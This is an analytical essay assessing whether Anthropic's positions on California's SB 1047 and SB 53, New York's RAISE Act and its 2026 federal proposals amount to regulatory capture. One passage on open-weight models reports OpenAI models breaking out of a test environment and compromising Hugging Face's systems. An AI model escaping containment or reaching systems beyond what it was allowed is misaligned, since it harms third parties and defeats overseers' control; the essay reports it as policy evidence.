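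On the same day, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter and argued that Congress should regulate AI instead. This counts against the view that the bill would have protected incumbents, because OpenAI and Meta would have shared in that protection, yet both seem to have seen the bill mainly as a burden.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

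The first objection is almost the opposite of the entrenchment charge. If Wiener had answered it by covering smaller models, he would have imposed new costs on the firms that Li and the Chamber of Progress wanted to protect. Newsom did not adopt Anthropic's approach to enforcement either. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he did not mention audits or injunctions.

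### Whether Anthropic weakened its own regulation

The letters fit poorly with a plan to raise rivals' costs. They look more like the work of a company that accepts the idea of regulation but wants less of it. They are still consistent with a different charge of capture, that Anthropic used its influence to make the rules easier on itself. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the bill's framework had survived but that changes recommended by Anthropic had loosened legal liability. Some people in the AI safety community accused the company of weakening the bill or even trying to kill it.

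Anthropic's requests lend this charge some support. The company defended the requirement to have a plan and be honest about it, which it already largely met, but opposed most of the requirements that would have been new to it, such as answering to a specialist regulator and reporting incidents within three days.

The important exception is liability for other people's misuse, which Anthropic asked for even though it would have exposed the company to enormous claims. Anthropic would also have had more to lose than a smaller competitor, since a start-up with $200 million in assets cannot pay more than $200 million, whatever damage it causes. But this limit also makes liability a poor substitute for prevention. If a catastrophe cost $50 billion, few developers could pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them too little reason to be careful.

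In its defence, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules. The first time it applied its policy to a product, it found many ambiguities. Dempsey called such policies "wet clay" and warned that the state might lock the industry into bad practices. That October, Anthropic replaced some of its 2023 testing rules, which supported his warning.

This is a good argument against letting an agency prescribe particular tests. It is less convincing as a reason to remove penalties for a company that has plainly been careless, since courts in many fields apply reasonable care without a settled list of best practices. It also has little bearing on the reporting deadline, for which Anthropic gave a separate reason. Anthropic eventually got its way on the deadline in SB 53, which allows 15 days (KQED, 2025).

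Anthropic's defenders add that a weaker bill had a better chance of becoming law. There is little sign of this in the votes. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 but approved the final one only 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in August but still saw substantial problems. But the opposition campaign had grown in the meantime, and an unamended bill might have done worse.

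In his August letter, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. In June 2026, a little ahead of that schedule, he called for mandatory testing, which suggests that the 2024 argument was more than an excuse for delay. But his reason was that the dangers had become clear, not that best practices had settled. If clear danger justifies legislating before the science is settled, immature best practices were a weaker reason to hold back in 2024 than Anthropic suggested, especially since Amodei was warning at the time of serious misuse within one to three years.

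## The replies of Clark and Amodei, and the exemption for smaller firms

Four months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of damaging the startup ecosystem, Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, partly because he thought it could hurt small companies. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks and required developers to disclose more about their models and report safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

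### Clark on the RAISE Act

Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought some definitions were too vague for developers to know how to comply. He worried that the state might penalise a company for a flawed safety plan before giving it a chance to fix the flaw, and that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could produce many needless reports. The bill also seemed to allow fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". He wanted state bills to focus on transparency, and ideally wanted a single national rule.

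Alex Bores, the state assembly member who wrote the bill, called much of this misleading. He said that RAISE applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for the final training runs of frontier models, and that courts typically save maximum fines for severe violations. Financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the first report could be short. He added that lobbyists were portraying the bill as a burden on startups and that Clark was helping to spread that falsehood.

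Bores was more convincing about small companies. A firm that can spend $100 million on computing for a training run is small only compared with Anthropic or Google, and a $5 million fine would add 5 per cent to that bill. Clark's complaint about vague definitions is harder to dismiss, because a new company has fewer lawyers to work out what an unclear law requires.

As with SB 1047, these objections count against the idea that Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals, but the changes Clark wanted would have eased the burden on Anthropic too. People who want to weaken a law also often cite concern for small firms. Anthropic later supported RAISE, and Amodei counts it among the laws the company helped to pass. By the time he wrote that, in June 2026, New York had amended the act to exempt smaller developers from its heavier duties.

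### Clark's answers to Sacks

Clark told Bloomberg in October 2025 that he found Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some. He wrote on X that working with startups had led Anthropic to update its views on regulation, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

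He also said that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that it would rather have one federal standard. He had taken this position before he came under pressure. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quotes a post from the previous month in which he wrote, "We have long said we would prefer a federal standard". This is a reasonable answer to Sacks's complaint about a "state regulatory frenzy", because companies that must follow many different state laws pay some compliance costs repeatedly, which hurts small firms most. But a single federal law could also entrench large companies if its duties were expensive and its coverage threshold low.

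Clark compared transparency rules to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. The comparison suited what Anthropic was asking for in 2025, because labels are cheap and SB 53 is largely a labelling law. But medicines and aircraft also need official approval before they go on sale, which costs far more than a label. Amodei's 2026 proposal for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration is much closer to such approval.

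By October 2026 Clark was using a more alarming comparison. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reports him telling an audience in Bangkok that leaving AI companies without robust legislation was like letting a race car loose at night without brakes. A critic could accept that AI is this dangerous and still worry that only the largest companies can afford to comply with such legislation.

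### Startups that buy and startups that compete

Amodei (2025) answered the charge more directly in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of startups, that they were among its most important customers, and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

This answers Sacks's wording, since most AI startups build products on somebody else's model. It doesn't answer the entrenchment charge, because the startups that buy Claude are not the ones that compete with it. A company that sells models wants many customers and few competitors. If a law drove a rival developer out of business, that developer's customers would have to buy elsewhere, quite possibly from Anthropic, and might pay more because they had fewer sellers to choose from.

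Amodei's reply does explain why Anthropic would not want safety rules to burden companies that only use AI models. Anthropic's proposals for frontier safety are consistent with this, since they apply to companies that develop models.

### What SB 53 asks of smaller developers

Amodei also wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had backed this protection for startups after suggesting an early form of it.

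The exemption is only partial. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

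| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
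| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Regularly send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | No | Yes |

Amodei was therefore wrong to say that the law applied only to the very largest companies. The mistake does little to support the entrenchment charge, though, because the lighter duties require little extra work. A developer would normally publish most of the required facts anyway when it launched a model. The threshold also gives fast-growing companies some time to prepare, because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company that first earned more than $500 million in 2027 would not have the heavier duties until 2028.

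Anthropic proposed an early, less generous version of the exemption. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published in July, suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and invited startups to comment. SB 53 also had a $100 million threshold at one stage. The committee says lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, partly by raising the figure to $500 million. So Anthropic can take credit for supporting an exemption, but the bill's critics probably did more to extend it to companies earning between $100 million and $500 million.

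The lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Amodei thought large companies could easily comply with the resulting law. He told KQED that Anthropic had followed such practices while growing fast, so "the other large companies in the space can do that as well" (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

### Well-funded newcomers

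Anthropic's June 2026 framework would treat some newcomers less gently. Anthropic proposed that it cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with plenty of investors' money and nothing to sell could therefore have the same duties as Anthropic. These invented companies show the difference:

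| Company | Under SB 53 | Under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million in AI revenue, $200 million in research, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> | Lighter duties | No duties |
| No revenue, $1.5 billion in research, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| $2 billion in AI revenue, largest model at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No duties | Full duties |

The first company would be better off under Anthropic's framework than under California's law. The second, the kind of newcomer that might one day threaten Anthropic, would have to publish a risk report every six months, bring in an independent evaluator, and maintain a security programme to guard against outsiders and its own staff.

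The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that the framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's Maxwell Zeff disagreed, and thought Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral could plausibly meet it. Each had raised billions of dollars but earned far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. A startup that raised $3 billion and spent it all on research over three years would be right on the threshold.

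Zeff suggested that any company able to develop a powerful model should follow the same rules because the risks are the same. This is a better argument, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. But anyone who makes it is no longer claiming that startups are exempt. They accept that some of Anthropic's competitors will have to pay to comply, and argue that this is right.

A company with a $1 billion research budget could probably afford the duties. Even if they cost $50 million a year, they would take 5 per cent of that budget, which would be a handicap but would hardly keep the company out of the market. Fines would also rise with global revenue, so a company with no sales might have little to pay.

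Other parts of the framework could be harder on newcomers. Each company would have to hire an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, although Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. A newcomer might have to compete with much larger companies for the few good evaluators. If an agency blocked further releases until a developer had corrected its violations, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, while a company waiting to launch its first model would have no income.

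Anthropic suggested protections against unfair treatment. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a decision quickly in court. Anthropic had its own reasons for wanting these protections. WIRED reports that a government export-control order had recently led the company to take its two most powerful models offline for everyone, and that the company then called for a fair and transparent process. Smaller companies would also benefit from the protections.

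### Open-weight models

The dispute is sharper over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. A startup can use one instead of paying for Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that Anthropic does not want to ban open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

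Critics call this regulatory capture disguised as national security. They expect open models to disappear because only large companies could afford to comply. Anthropic answers that the tests would depend on capability and that smaller developers would be exempt. Mishcon de Reya agrees with this structure but thinks AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. Most small open-source teams would fall well below the June framework's spending threshold, and the framework would mainly affect large companies that give away powerful models.

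Companies that release their models' weights could be at a disadvantage even if everyone took the same tests. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators judge the risk that remains after a developer's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block suspicious ones and withdraw the model. Developers of open models can't do this with copies people have downloaded, and users can train those copies to stop refusing dangerous requests. A closed model might therefore pass where an equally capable open model failed.

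This would reflect a real difference in risk, so it is not in itself evidence of capture. It would also suit Anthropic commercially. A free alternative helps keep Claude's price down, even for startups that never use it, so on this issue Anthropic's interests differ from those of the customers Amodei said he wanted to protect. WIRED reports that some AI researchers saw a similar motive when Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models. They argued that Anthropic's real aim was to get Chinese open-weight models banned, which would leave thousands of American businesses looking for a replacement.

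Closed models can also be unsafe. Mishcon de Reya points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and took about ten days to identify the problem. The incident is a good reason to test closed models as strictly as open ones, as Anthropic proposes, rather than rely on closed weights as a safeguard.

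### Tougher state bills and a weaker federal draft

In 2026 Anthropic supported state laws that went beyond transparency. Amodei says it helped pass Illinois's SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, that law will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Anthropic also broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require developers to have independent evaluators assess their models every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. This was a large change from 2024, when audits were Amodei's main remaining worry about SB 1047.

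Anthropic's draft federal law was much milder. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

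An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but the two differed in important ways. The framework had included an option to block further releases when an evaluation found a significant risk, even one that was not imminent, or when a developer had failed to complete its reports. It had also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have overridden some state laws without meeting that standard.

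Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. To him, the draft read as if business interests had been put ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

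Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the text translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft bill is not a wish list, but replied that Anthropic was apparently content with a compromise he would find unacceptable.

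Amodei distanced himself from the draft on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that his team had gone beyond its intended task and made mistakes, and that he had not read the text himself. His account may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

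The episode is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals with costs, since lenient rules on blocking models would help those rivals too. It better supports the suspicion, which SB 1047 had already raised, that the company asks for regulation in public and then softens the details.

Amodei's more recent ideas could affect competition more than any reporting duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on how far AI can speed up its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so such a law had become more likely. Anthropic's rivals could catch up if the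 law slowed only the most advanced models, but the leaders would stay ahead if it held every company to the same rate of progress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) listed regulatory capture among the accusations Anthropic had faced for supporting regulation. In his November essay, he writes that the company's strategy of drawing competitors towards safer practices "works better if you are the leading company". Anyone who believes this has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for wanting Anthropic to stay ahead.
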